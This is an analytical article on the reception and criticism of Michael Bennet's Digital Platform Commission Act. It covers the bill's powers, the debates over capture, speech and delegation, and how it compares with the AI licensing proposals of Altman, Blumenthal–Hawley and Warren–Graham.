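# Reception and criticism of Michael Bennet's proposal for a federal digital and AI regulator

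## What Bennet proposed and who supported it

The Digital Platform Commission Act is a bill to create a federal regulator for online services such as social networks, search engines and marketplaces. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced it in May 2022. In May 2023 he and Senator Peter Welch of Vermont introduced a second version that also covers some AI services. Neither version left committee. In the spring of 2023 Bennet also introduced bills for a cabinet-level AI task force and for officials in federal agencies to oversee emerging technology, as Nextgov reported in *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023).

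Bennet proposed the Federal Digital Platform Commission (the Commission) as an independent commission, a multi-member agency whose design keeps the president from controlling it directly, as the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) did until June 2026. Its main tool would be rulemaking, the power to issue binding regulations under a law passed by Congress. The bill does not include licensing, which would require government permission to build or release a product or run a business. But supporters and opponents often discussed the bill together with plans to license AI developers, and some of the same worries came up about both, including regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

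### The Commission and its powers

Under the U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, the president would appoint five commissioners to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could come from the same party. The bill does not limit the president's power to fire them, so the Commission's independence would rest on the fixed terms, the party limit and any protection courts read into the law.

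The Commission would regulate platforms in line with "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", a standard also found in the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The bill lists seven purposes: competition; consumer protection; preventing harmful concentrations of private power over critical digital infrastructure; access to platforms for civic and economic life; access to government services and public safety; a marketplace of ideas with a diversity of views; and fair, transparent and safe platform algorithms. The Commission could issue rules to carry out the legislation, and would have to tailor them to a platform's size and dominance.

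The bill defines a digital platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary between users, and between users and sellers or the service's own offerings. The definition excludes small platform businesses, and the Small Business Administration would have 180 days to define "small". It also excludes companies for which online sales are a trivial part of their business, and news organizations whose primary purpose is to deliver news that they write, edit and report themselves. A site that mainly aggregates other outlets' stories would therefore probably not be exempt. The Commission could choose not to regulate any other platform or class of platforms, and could reverse that decision later.

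To find violations, the Commission could examine how a platform's managers run the business and demand "full and complete information", including data flows, from the platform and its owners. It could order a company to stop a practice or to compensate victims. People who claimed harm could complain to the Commission or sue in federal court, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents.

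A platform that knowingly broke the law would owe a civil penalty, which the Commission would set at whatever amount it judged enough to deter future violations. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offense. A platform's total penalties in a year could not exceed 15 percent of its global revenue in the year before, so a firm with $100 billion in global revenue could owe at most $15 billion. Critics have cited the 15 percent figure for the 2022 bill, and the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022), from Bennet's office, also gives it. The 2023 text keeps it unchanged.

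A separate fine for late annual reports seems to fall outside that ceiling. It starts at $10,000 a day for the first 30 days. After that, the Commission could charge up to 1 percent of global revenue, or $1 billion for the same firm. The wording is unclear about whether the 1 percent limits each day's fine or the total.

### Systemically important digital platforms

The heavier obligations would mostly apply to systemically important digital platforms, which the Commission would designate for extra rules, reporting and oversight because of their national effects. The Commission would have to designate any platform that is open to the public on one side, has significant engagement among its users, does business mainly across state or national borders, and has significant nationwide economic, social or political impacts. It would define such impacts through rulemaking, and could consider a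 platform's market power and number of daily users, its ability to shape the spread of news, how much businesses depend on it to reach customers, and how badly exclusion from it would hurt a person. A small business that met all these criteria would lose its exemption.

Little would follow automatically from designation. The Commission could demand annual reports. Within 180 days of the Senate confirming a third commissioner, it would also have to decide whether to write rules for these platforms on a list of subjects:

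- data portability and interoperability, which let users move their data and let rival services connect
- the fairness and transparency of algorithms, and audits and explanations of them
- terms of service, including policies on removing content
- regular public assessments of the risks from harmful content
- disclosure to the Commission, outside auditors and researchers
- access for people with disabilities

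The Commission could decide against all of these. The bill contains few rules and mostly grants the power to write them, so it is hard to predict what a company would have to do.

Designated platforms would also face additional merger review. Companies planning large mergers already notify the FTC and the Justice Department under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. If a designated platform were on either side of a deal, the Commission would also receive the filing and could advise the two agencies on it. The agencies would have to give its recommendation "substantial weight", but the Commission could not veto the deal. The agencies could also reject a merger that broke no antitrust law if it conflicted with the Commission's other purposes. In principle, they could block a deal because it threatened the diversity of views online.

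### The Code Council

The Code Council, an 18-member advisory body, would propose codes of conduct and technical standards to the Commission. Six members would represent platforms, with at least three of those members representing systemically important ones. Six would come from public interest groups, universities and other noncommercial backgrounds, and six would be technical experts. Members other than the platform representatives could not hold a financial interest in the industry unless the Commission found it minimal and waived the ban.

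The Commission starts the process of making a code, either on its own initiative or after a public petition or a Council vote. The Council then gathers comments and votes on a proposal 180 to 360 days after the process starts. The Commission takes comments for another 45 to 90 days. It then adopts, changes or rejects the proposal, publicly explains why, and issues any resulting rule through the ordinary federal procedure. The two comment stages alone would take at least 225 days, although supporters promoted the process as agile.

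The Council could not issue rules, and the Commission could write rules without consulting it. Under the bill's wording, a Council vote only allows the Commission to start the code process, although Bennet's office, in the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023), describes the Council as able to start it.

### What changed in 2023

Bennet and Welch introduced the revised bill on May 18, 2023, two days after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed a new AI agency at a Senate hearing. The bill kept the five-member structure and the planned budget, which rises from $100 million a year to $500 million. Other parts differ from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022), which Welch introduced as a House member. Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, called that year's House and Senate bills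 "nearly identical".

The 2022 bill defined an algorithmic process as software that ranks, recommends or withholds information. In the 2023 version, Bennet and Welch expanded the definition to include software that generates content or makes decisions. They also added the phrase "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes" to the definition of a digital platform, and a finding that generative AI could magnify the harms platforms already cause. They added audits, accountability and explainability of algorithms to the list of possible rules for systemically important platforms. The 2022 list already included public risk assessments and outside audits to check their accuracy, and the revision only specified that the assessments should cover harms from algorithms.

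The provisions on children were new and firmer than those on AI. Within 180 days of having three confirmed members, the Commission would have to establish an age-appropriate design code, with privacy and design requirements and a list of prohibited features. Axios, in *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023), pointed to the United Kingdom and California as places with similar codes. The Commission would also have to begin developing age verification standards by the same deadline, but it would have no such duty to write rules on auditing algorithms.

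The revised bill's reach over AI developers is uncertain. Its definition of a platform covers services that mediate between users "and" between users and the service's own offerings. On a strict reading, a basic chatbot might not be a platform because it does not connect its users with each other, although the mention of generated content suggests that Bennet and Welch meant to include it. Designation looks like the harder problem, because it still requires significant engagement among users, and the listed rules on audits and explainability are for designated platforms. A social network that added a chatbot would easily fit. A company that only sold access to an AI model might never qualify, and the Commission would then have to rely on its general rulemaking power to regulate it.

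The bill would not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. The word "licensee" appears in a clause on investigation reports that closely follows one in the Communications Act, but no provision creates a license.

### Bennet's case for delegation

Bennet's central argument is that Congress is too slow and lacks the expertise to regulate this industry itself. According to his office's press release, *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), the existing agencies cannot do so either, because the FTC and the Justice Department cover the whole economy, lack expert staff, and can mostly only respond to individual cases after something has gone wrong.

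He applied the argument to AI in a Senate floor speech on June 21, 2023, excerpted by his office in *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023). He described his plan as "an FCC for digital platforms". He argued that senators do not write airline safety guidelines, and that they leave drug approvals to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because earlier Congresses knew the expertise belonged there. It therefore made no sense, he said, to expect Congress to regulate a technology "moving at quantum speed like AI". He feared that AI would repeat the previous 20 years of unregulated social media. He said he had no monopoly on wisdom and welcomed a debate, but maintained that a dedicated expert agency was the best solution.

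These precedents support delegation in general better than they support this particular agency. Bennet's office, in its one-page summary *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), cites the FDA, the FCC and the Federal Aviation Administration as "dedicated independent agencies". Only the FCC is an independent commission; the other two sit inside cabinet departments. A company also needs permission from the FDA to sell a new drug, and from the aviation agency to put a new type of airliner into service. Bennet's Commission would have no comparable power. To the extent that advance approval explains why drugs and airliners are safe, their record is little evidence of how well his design would work.

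### Where the idea came from and who endorsed it

Bennet took much of the plan from people who had worked on telecommunications policy. Harold Feld's *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019) drew on a century of telephone and broadcasting law to argue for a regulator devoted to platforms. Feld, a senior vice president at Public Knowledge, thought Congress could either create a new agency or greatly expand an existing one. He also proposed a new test of dominance, the "cost of exclusion". Under this test, regulators should treat a platform as dominant if being shut out of it costs a person or business enough. The factors for designation in Bennet's bill include a similar test. When Bennet introduced the bill, Public Knowledge said the bill drew on Feld's concepts.

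Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, wrote the foreword to Feld's book. A year later he worked out a more detailed plan with Phil Verveer, a former FCC and State Department official, and Gene Kimmelman, a consumer advocate and former president of Public Knowledge. Their paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman 2020), proposed a Digital Platform Agency with three commissioners and a Code Council. They wanted the agency to manage risks instead of dictating how companies operate, and to build on two old common law principles. The duty of care obliges a company to identify and reduce the harm its products may cause, and the duty to deal obliges the provider of an essential service to give everyone impartial access. Bennet's bill endorses both duties and the focus on risk. Wheeler and his co-authors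 considered prior approval unsuitable for fast-moving digital technology, which probably helps explain why the bill has no licensing.

Their appendix, *A New Approach to Regulation* (2020), justifies the Code Council on the grounds that companies know their technology and that an industry code is easier to update than a traditional regulation. It cites fire codes, which began with a meeting of sprinkler manufacturers and insurers in 1895, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that regulates brokers under government supervision. One author had helped to create a voluntary consumer code for mobile phone companies, and found that the need for consensus gave every participant a veto and that there was no good way to deal with a company that later ignored the code. The appendix therefore calls for an agency that could enforce the codes, and write its own if cooperation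 failed.

Feld was warier of leaving such choices to companies. He wrote that pressing platforms to adopt "voluntary" codes on content was corrosive to democracy because it let Congress avoid hard decisions. Bennet's Code Council could propose both voluntary and binding codes, so the bill is closer on this point to Wheeler and his coauthors. Bennet also followed them in preferring a new agency to an expanded FTC. Justin Hendrix (2022), in *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*, compared the bill with a House alternative, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, which would have put a new bureau inside the FTC.

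Wheeler and Feld endorsed the bill at its launch. Wheeler called it "visionary" and praised its "agile regulatory model" as much as the new agency. Feld, speaking for Public Knowledge, said the bill would put a full-time "cop on the beat". Public Knowledge also valued the Commission's independence, which it expected to stop future presidents of either party from manipulating platforms for political advantage. That expectation looks optimistic, because the bill does not limit the firing of commissioners.

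Bennet's office collected other statements of support, including from Verveer, the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton, the Center for Humane Technology and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. The plan had serious backers in competition and communications policy, but Wheeler, Verveer and Feld were in large part endorsing their own ideas. Weiser was fairly measured, calling the bill an important step toward a federal framework and stressing the discussion it would encourage. These endorsements all date from May 2022, a year before Bennet and Welch added the provisions on generative AI.

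## Objections to the Commission: innovation, capture, unstable rules and speech

Most published criticism of the Digital Platform Commission Act came from free-market policy groups, and much of it dates from 2022 and concerns the first version of the bill. The critics disagreed about what was wrong with the large platforms, and some wanted Congress to act, but almost all objected to how much the bill leaves for the Commission to decide.

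### Innovation and the record of older regulators

In a June 2022 RealClearPolicy article, *The Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be a Big Mistake*, Thomas Lenard, a senior fellow at the Technology Policy Institute, argued that the new agency would "severely hamper innovation". Bennet had cited older expert regulators in support of his proposal, but Lenard replied that many of them did badly. The Interstate Commerce Commission made it harder for railroads to adopt new technology and compete with trucks, and kept them running unprofitable services until they faced bankruptcy. It also allowed legal cartels to keep trucking prices high. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept air fares high, and they fell sharply after deregulation. Lenard also blamed the FCC for delaying mobile phones by years, and for artificially creating a class of competing local phone companies, most of which went bankrupt.

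The railroad and airline examples are weaker than they look. The ICC and the aeronautics board controlled prices and decided who could enter the market, and much of the damage Lenard describes came from those two powers. Bennet's 2023 bill contains neither power, so no company would have to file its prices or get a permit to open. But the text does not completely rule out price regulation. One of the Commission's purposes is to protect consumers from "unjust, unreasonable" practices, a phrase from old telephone-rate regulation, and the section on complaints mentions investigating the lawfulness of "a charge". A future Commission could try to use this wording to limit, for example, the cut app stores take from developers.

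Welch's 2022 House companion bill came closer to the older model. It required the Commission to find that transferring a digital platform to a new owner served the public interest before the transfer could proceed, although the Commission could exempt some classes of platforms. Investors often back start-ups in the hope of selling them, so this requirement could have discouraged some new companies. Bennet's version, which the 2023 bill followed, did not include it.

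Lenard's telephone example is a better comparison for the bill. The competing phone companies depended on rules that made the established carriers connect with them and lease them parts of their networks. Interoperability rules for platforms would work similarly. Mark MacCarthy, a Brookings fellow who supports a digital regulator, conceded at a November 2023 webinar that introducing competition "didn't work all that successfully" in telecommunications, but he said it would have been impossible without a regulator (Brookings Institution, *Regulating Digital Industries*, webinar transcript, 2023).

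MacCarthy also argued that for most of American history regulation was "the handmaiden of innovation", and that broadcasting, airlines and pharmaceuticals all flourished under it. Airlines grew quickly under a board that also made passengers overpay, so he and Lenard can both be right about them, but neither isolates the effect of regulation on innovation. Lenard's observation that no great technology company has come out of Europe doesn't isolate it either, because Europe differs from the United States in many other ways and adopted its main platform rules after the American companies were already dominant.

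Tom Wheeler, whose work shaped the bill, partly agrees with Lenard about past regulation. On an October 2023 panel with Bennet and Welch, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Techlash* (2023), he said that industrial-era regulation could be "anti-innovative" because agencies had copied the rigid management of the factories they oversaw. He expected the Commission's focus on risk to avoid this. The bill encourages this approach "where relevant and practical", so the Commission could still choose detailed rules.

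Lenard also noted, correctly, that neither the Commission nor the Code Council would have to analyze the costs and benefits of a proposal. The 2023 version did not fix this. It also exempts the Commission from White House decisions under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which is meant to limit how much information agencies demand, and so removes one existing check on compliance costs. The main safeguard is a ten-member panel that, at some point after the law's first five years, would study the Commission and recommend whether it should continue. The ICC lasted for more than a century, so a built-in review has some value. But the bill sets no deadline for the panel, and the Commission would survive a negative report unless Congress acted.

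### Capture

Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist then at the philanthropic network Stand Together, told The Spectator that the bill would declare some platforms "too big to fail" and then invite them to help write the rules. He expected an internet that was "comfortable for the big incumbents". "Too big to fail" is misleading, because designation would bring extra obligations and no promise of a rescue. His point about writing the rules is better, although platforms would hold only a third of the seats on the Code Council, and Senator Michael Bennet's office stressed in 2022 that the Council's recommendations would not be binding on their own. Platforms would still have a good deal of influence over the agenda. A platform representative would chair the Council every other year and serve as vice chair in the other years, while the six technical experts could hold neither post. Platforms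 could also petition the Commission to start work on a code or to stop enforcing a rule.

Bennet presented the industry's involvement as a strength. At the Brookings Institution panel, moderator Cecilia Kang of *The New York Times* asked how the government could recruit AI experts when private salaries were so high. Bennet admitted that "we can't afford the people that we need". He hoped the mission would attract some of them, and said experts from the industry would help inform the Commission's work. Capture could begin in one way without anyone intending it, because an agency short of engineers would have to ask the platforms' engineers what was technically possible.

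Marshall Van Alstyne, a professor of information systems at Boston University, thought the Commission's main weakness was a lack of money. He said in TechTarget's *Policymaker proposes commission to oversee digital platforms* that more oversight was good in principle, but that the industry could outspend nearly any government-funded institution. He wanted government oversight combined with enough transparency for companies to watch their competitors and report misdeeds.

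The bill would partly allow this. Anyone, including a rival, could report a violation, and the Commission could not dismiss the complaint just because the complainant had suffered no direct harm. But rivals would need to see what a platform was doing, and the bill's list of possible disclosure rules covers disclosure to the Commission, auditors and researchers, not competitors. Companies also have a motive to exaggerate each other's offenses. The Commission would have 180 days to finish many of these investigations, and handling many complaints from rivals could take up much of its staff's time. To stretch its budget, it could recruit unpaid software engineers and data scientists to look for violations, but this seems unlikely to close the gap that worried Van Alstyne.

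Capture can also come from the cost of compliance, even if the regulator is honest and well funded. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, argued in 2022 that large companies could hire experts to handle complex regulations while small competitors would struggle. It compared the Commission to the tax authorities and state motor vehicle offices, but did not estimate the cost of compliance. The bill addresses much of this concern by excluding small platform businesses and reserving the heavier obligations for systemically important platforms. Interoperability rules might also help small companies more than the paperwork hurt them. The bill does less for medium-sized companies, which could face the Commission's general rules without the resources of Google or Meta. The number of companies affected would depend on how the Small Business Administration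 defined "small".

Supporters of a digital regulator disagree about how serious the danger of capture is. In the Brookings Institution webinar, Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chairman, said that capture is more common at agencies that oversee a single industry than at generalist ones. MacCarthy replied that the industry could just as easily capture a digital unit inside the FTC, and that nobody proposes to close the FDA because drug companies might influence it. He suggested limits on the jobs officials could take after leaving, and terms of perhaps ten years. Bennet's bill has neither, though he could add both without changing the rest of the design. It bars commissioners from holding a significant financial interest in the industry, with no waivers, but they serve five-year terms, and only general federal ethics law would restrict a move to a platform afterward.

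Chris Lewis, the president of Public Knowledge, said at the same webinar that he was more afraid of having no "cop on the beat" than of capture. His argument is persuasive only if a captured regulator is no worse than none. In Lenard's trucking example, the captured regulator was worse, because the ICC protected cartels that would otherwise have been illegal.

Michael Nelson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought that industry would sway Congress before an agency existed. Speaking from the audience at the October 2023 panel, he drew on his work on telecommunications reform in the Clinton White House. He recalled that a streamlined proposal in 1994 became a "monster bill" as each part of the industry inserted language to hold back the others. He gave a comprehensive digital agency a one in a thousand chance, citing capture, rent-seeking and campaign finance. Welch and Bennet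 largely agreed with him about campaign finance, and Bennet cited the 2022 climate law as proof that Congress could sometimes overcome it. Neither explained how they would stop industry from reshaping their own bill in the same way.

### Unstable rules

Chilson also compared the plan to the fight over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. He asked readers of The Spectator to imagine the same "policy ping pong" over every controversial issue on the internet. The FCC had placed internet providers under stricter, utility-style regulation in 2015 and reversed itself in 2017 under a new chairman. The National Taxpayers Union cited Chilson's example and predicted another reversal if the Senate confirmed Gigi Sohn to the FCC. Sohn withdrew in 2023, but the FCC restored the stricter regulation in April 2024, and a federal appeals court struck it down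 in January 2025.

Little in Bennet's bill would prevent the same thing from happening to platforms, and some of the drafting would make it more likely. The president would choose the chair, and three of the five commissioners could come from the president's party. The bill staggers the terms of Code Council members but not those of commissioners. If the Senate confirmed the first five at about the same time, their terms would all end together, and one president could replace the entire Commission.

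The National Taxpayers Union overstated how quickly a new majority could undo its predecessor's work, because the Commission would need to take public comment before repealing a rule, just as it would before issuing one. But the Commission could also decline to regulate a whole class of platforms, and the bill sets no procedure for making or reversing that decision. Both the House bill of 2022 and the Senate bill of 2023 refer to a provision on "repeal of prior rules" that neither contains, which suggests that an earlier draft limited the Commission's power to repeal rules while it had vacant seats.

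Bennet sees his plan as a source of stability. At the Brookings Institution panel, held the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, he said that the country could not regulate one administration at a time and needed Congress to legislate "so that we can have predictable rules of the road". A law is harder to reverse than an executive order, and the Commission would probably outlast several presidents, but its rules might not. Bennet and Wheeler want rules that change with the technology but stay the same when a new president takes office. However, the discretion that would let the Commission update its rules for new technology would also let it change them under a new administration.

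The National Taxpayers Union claimed that the public was also turning against regulation. It cited a Pew Research Center survey in which the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of technology companies fell from 56 percent in 2021 to 44 percent in 2022. Support dropped from 70 to 58 percent among liberal Democrats and from 59 to 35 percent among conservative Republicans. The survey covered regulation in general, not a new commission. It also predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what people think about regulating AI. Still, such large swings in a single year give some support to Chilson's worry, since commissioners appointed by elected politicians would feel pressure from changes in public opinion.

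### Speech

In *A Federal Digital Platform Commission Is a 'Cure' Worse Than the Disease*, published in RealClearMarkets in June 2023, Randolph May, president of the free-market Free State Foundation, wrote that he feared the government more than social media companies. He thinks the companies censor too much and has criticized them for restricting posts about Hunter Biden's laptop and the origins of COVID. But he argued that "public interest" and "disinformation" were both so vague that officials could use them to suppress opinions they disliked. He cited as a precedent the Fairness Doctrine, under which the FCC relied on the public interest standard to make broadcasters present all sides of controversial issues.

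May overstated the role of disinformation in the bill. The word appears in the findings, in a list of harms, and among the kinds of expertise that could qualify someone for the Code Council. It is not in the Commission's purposes or on the list of possible rules. The closest rule on that list, on risk assessments for "harmful content", would require platforms to report, not to remove posts. But the bill does not define harmful content, and a platform might remove more than it had to if the agency reading its reports could also fine it 15 percent of its revenue.

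His objection to the public interest standard is stronger. Philip Napoli, a professor of public policy at Duke University, had defended the standard a year earlier in an article in The Hill, *It's time to bring the public interest standard to digital platforms*. Since 1927, he wrote, the government has treated broadcasters as public trustees with duties to protect children, preserve competition and inform citizens. The Supreme Court found this treatment consistent with the First Amendment, even though it somewhat limited broadcasters' speech. Propaganda and content harmful to minors helped motivate those duties, and Napoli saw the same problems on platforms. He conceded that critics had called the standard meaningless and too close to industry interests, and thought Congress could learn from this "checkered history".

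The legal comparison with broadcasting is difficult to sustain. The Court accepted limits on broadcasters largely because radio frequencies are scarce, and in 1997 it refused to apply that reasoning to the internet. In 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, it indicated that a platform's choices about what to include in its feed are generally protected expression. The Commission could probably still require some transparency, which MacCarthy expected courts to uphold, but anything like a Fairness Doctrine for social media would face serious legal difficulty. The Communications Act, from which Bennet borrowed much of his wording, also protects broadcasters by specifically denying the FCC the power of censorship. His bill omits that protection and mentions the First Amendment only in its findings.

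The Commission's weak independence makes this omission more serious. Leibowitz told the Brookings Institution webinar that he had felt free of political pressure even as a minority commissioner under President George W. Bush, but he expected the Supreme Court to end the protection from dismissal that had made this possible. The FTC lost that protection in June 2026, and courts are now unlikely to read it into Bennet's bill. Without it, a president could dismiss commissioners who refused to pursue a platform that had offended the White House.

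The trade group NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, also objected on grounds of speech on May 12, 2022, the day Bennet introduced the bill. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, accused progressives of already setting up a "Ministry of Truth" and wanting more control over the internet, but he cited no provision of the bill. Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology trade group, seems to have made no statement about the bill. NetChoice's reaction is some evidence against Chilson's prediction that the Commission would suit the big incumbents, although companies can oppose a regulator at first and learn to influence it later.

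### Whether existing agencies could do the job

Joel Thayer, the president of the Digital Progress Institute and a former FCC staff member, favors stronger regulation of large technology companies but told The Spectator that he was not sure it required "a whole new agency". He preferred narrower bills that would use existing agencies. The Open App Markets Act would give those agencies a framework for a specific market, and Senator Roger Wicker's PRO-SPEECH Act would send consumer complaints to the FTC. Szabo also thought the government already had enough regulators.

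MacCarthy made a more detailed case for a specialist agency in the Brookings Institution's *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023). His main example was data portability, the right to move one's data from one company to another, which European privacy law gave people in 2018. The law did not settle what counted as a person's data, because an email or a contact list also contains information about other people. Regulators decided that users could take records of their interactions without the other people's consent, but could not take the conclusions a company had drawn from the users' behavior. The company receiving the records could not use the information about other people for its own purposes, such as marketing.

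A later European law, the Digital Markets Act, also requires portability, but to help rivals compete with dominant platforms. A new social network might want to contact the people on a user's list and invite them to join, which the privacy regulators had forbidden. MacCarthy concluded that somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much competition, and that one agency should be responsible for both.

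This is a good argument for expert rulemaking and for having one agency handle both privacy and competition, but a weaker one for creating a new agency. The European regulators in his example already existed, and the FTC already handles both subjects. MacCarthy answered that the FTC enforces the law across the whole economy and could not do that well while also supervising one industry. In the webinar, he also cited the ICC as a warning, since Congress gave it authority over telephone rates in 1910 and it did nothing with that authority for 20 years. He was still willing to start with the FTC and move its digital work to a new agency later, and said he would be content to stop at the FTC if it worked. His disagreement with Thayer is therefore mostly about the long run.

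Wheeler told the October 2023 panel that he learned the need for a new structure from running the FCC in the digital era under "a statute written in 1934 when television didn't even exist". Old laws can hold back capable regulators, but Congress could address this by giving an existing agency a new law. The bill also borrows heavily from that 1934 statute, and the Commission would hire staff under the Classification Act of 1949.

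In his best reply to Thayer, Bennet told the panel that he would support a privacy law, but that if Congress managed to pass one it would "never do anything else", leaving antitrust and foreign interference unaddressed. Leibowitz saw the same difficulty in Congress but would have taken a privacy law on its own "in a heartbeat", because members of both parties already agreed on about 90 percent of what should go into it.

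## How it compares with the licensing plans of Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley, and Warren and Graham

Bennet and Welch's bill creates no license, but Welch spoke as if it might. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, he promoted their planned commission, then told the witnesses that "you don't build an AI system without getting a license" and compared AI to nuclear reactors. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing includes both remarks. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the reactor comparison "a great analogy". A viewer could reasonably have concluded that the bill was a licensing plan. Altman proposed a licensing plan at the hearing, and two pairs of senators published their own later that year. These three plans differ from each other about as much as they differ from Bennet's.

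### The May 2023 hearing

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". A broad range of experts and organizations would help write and update the safety standards. The statement did not mention a new agency, but Altman proposed one in person when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. The agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and outside experts would audit the results.

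Altman was less definite about where the threshold should be. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure was the computing power used to train a model, although the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's behavior or beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the license for the approach to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, and not for what models could do at the time. These answers don't fit together very well, because earlier in the hearing he had named existing models' ability to manipulate and persuade as one of his greatest concerns. His first example might therefore already have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023.

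Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, went further on the agency. He thought the United States probably needed a cabinet-level organization for AI, and eventually an international one. He proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a company would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. The agency would also monitor products after release and could recall them. He usually based the need for review on how many people a product would reach. He said somebody should examine a product before it reached 100 million people, but a company could first release it to one million or ten million and find problems at that scale. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules look serious but change little and "keep out the little players".

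Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, was the only witness to resist a new agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked her whether the country should have an AI agency, she answered "I don't think so". On licenses she said "some of them potentially, yes". She later explained that she did not want to delay action on present risks when existing regulators could already act. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized, nimble agency, she answered "Oh, absolutely". She then returned to her more general point that Congress should make sure the government has the skills and resources to regulate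 uses of AI. Her final position was compatible with a new agency, but she never endorsed one.

The two senators running the hearing also had doubts. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair from Connecticut, said companies would "run circles around" even ten new agencies if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said industries usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to oversee them. He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus replied that lawsuits could take a decade or more and would miss some harms, such as mass-produced misinformation.

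### The two Senate plans

Less than four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing body anyway. Their one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The framework also includes the right to sue that Hawley had asked for in May and strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

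WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described the framework as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. That is a fair reading, but the framework uses "register" and "license" almost interchangeably and does not specify when the body could reject an applicant. It requires developers to have a testing program but does not specify what results are good enough. Altman's plan is stricter on this point because a model must pass particular tests. The framework covers more models than his plan, because it names GPT-4 and he had said that the models of the day did not need a license.

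Graham had compared AI to nuclear power at the hearing, and wanted an agency that could put a company out of business by taking away its license. The bill he introduced with Elizabeth Warren on July 27, 2023, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, gives this power to a new commission but applies it to large platforms. Lenhart (2023) explains in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* that a platform becomes "dominant", and needs a license to operate, when it passes thresholds for monthly users and net annual sales. Every year its chief executive and two other senior officers must certify that it is following the law. The licensing office can revoke the license for repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct that caused harm and that the company did nothing to fix. A reactor is inspected before it is switched on, but a dominant company that already had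 its license could release a new AI model without showing it to the licensing office first.

In most other ways, Warren and Graham's bill is the closest of the three to Bennet's. The Milken Institute found that many of its requirements, including the new commission, also appear in bills such as his, but listed the license among its unusual features. Warren and Graham also decided more themselves. Their bill bans dominant platforms from favoring their own products and from forcing customers to buy one service to get another. Lenhart thinks the bill might make Google, Amazon and Microsoft spin off their cloud computing businesses. Bennet would leave nearly all such choices to his Commission, so the common complaint that his bill delegates too much has less force against Warren and Graham's. Companies would know more of their obligations in advance under Warren and Graham's bill, though many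 would probably like those obligations less.

A small difference between the definitions of a platform also matters for AI. Warren and Graham list several kinds of service joined by "or", including services that let users query a large volume of information. A chatbot could qualify on that basis alone, but the "and" in Bennet's definition may exclude it.

| | Altman's testimony | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Warren–Graham bill | Bennet–Welch bill |
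|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who it covers** | Developers of the most capable AI models | Developers of advanced general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses | Dominant platforms; the privacy rules also reach smaller companies | Digital platforms other than small ones, with extra rules for systemically important ones |
| **What triggers oversight** | A model's abilities, or the computing power used to train it | The type of model or its use | Sales and number of users | Connecting users with each other and with goods or services; for the extra rules, user engagement and national impact |
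| **Permission first?** | Yes, for development and release | Yes, though the grounds for refusal are open | Yes, for a dominant platform to operate, but not for each model | No |
| **Who decides** | A new agency, with outside auditors | A new independent oversight body | A licensing office in a new commission | The five-member Commission |
| **Penalties** | Loss of the license; no fines specified | Enforcement by the body, and lawsuits; no amounts | Loss of the license for repeated, egregious misconduct, plus other enforcement | Fines of up to 15 percent of global revenue a year, and orders to stop or to compensate victims |

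The full text of the 2023 bill supports the "no" in the last column. The Communications Act requires a license to broadcast and sets out how the FCC grants, renews and revokes one. Bennet borrowed from other parts of that law but left those provisions out. The closest the bill comes to advance control is its enforcement section, which lets the Commission order a company to refrain from something if it believes the company "will violate" the law. The Commission could use this power to stop a planned release, but only if the release would break an existing rule.

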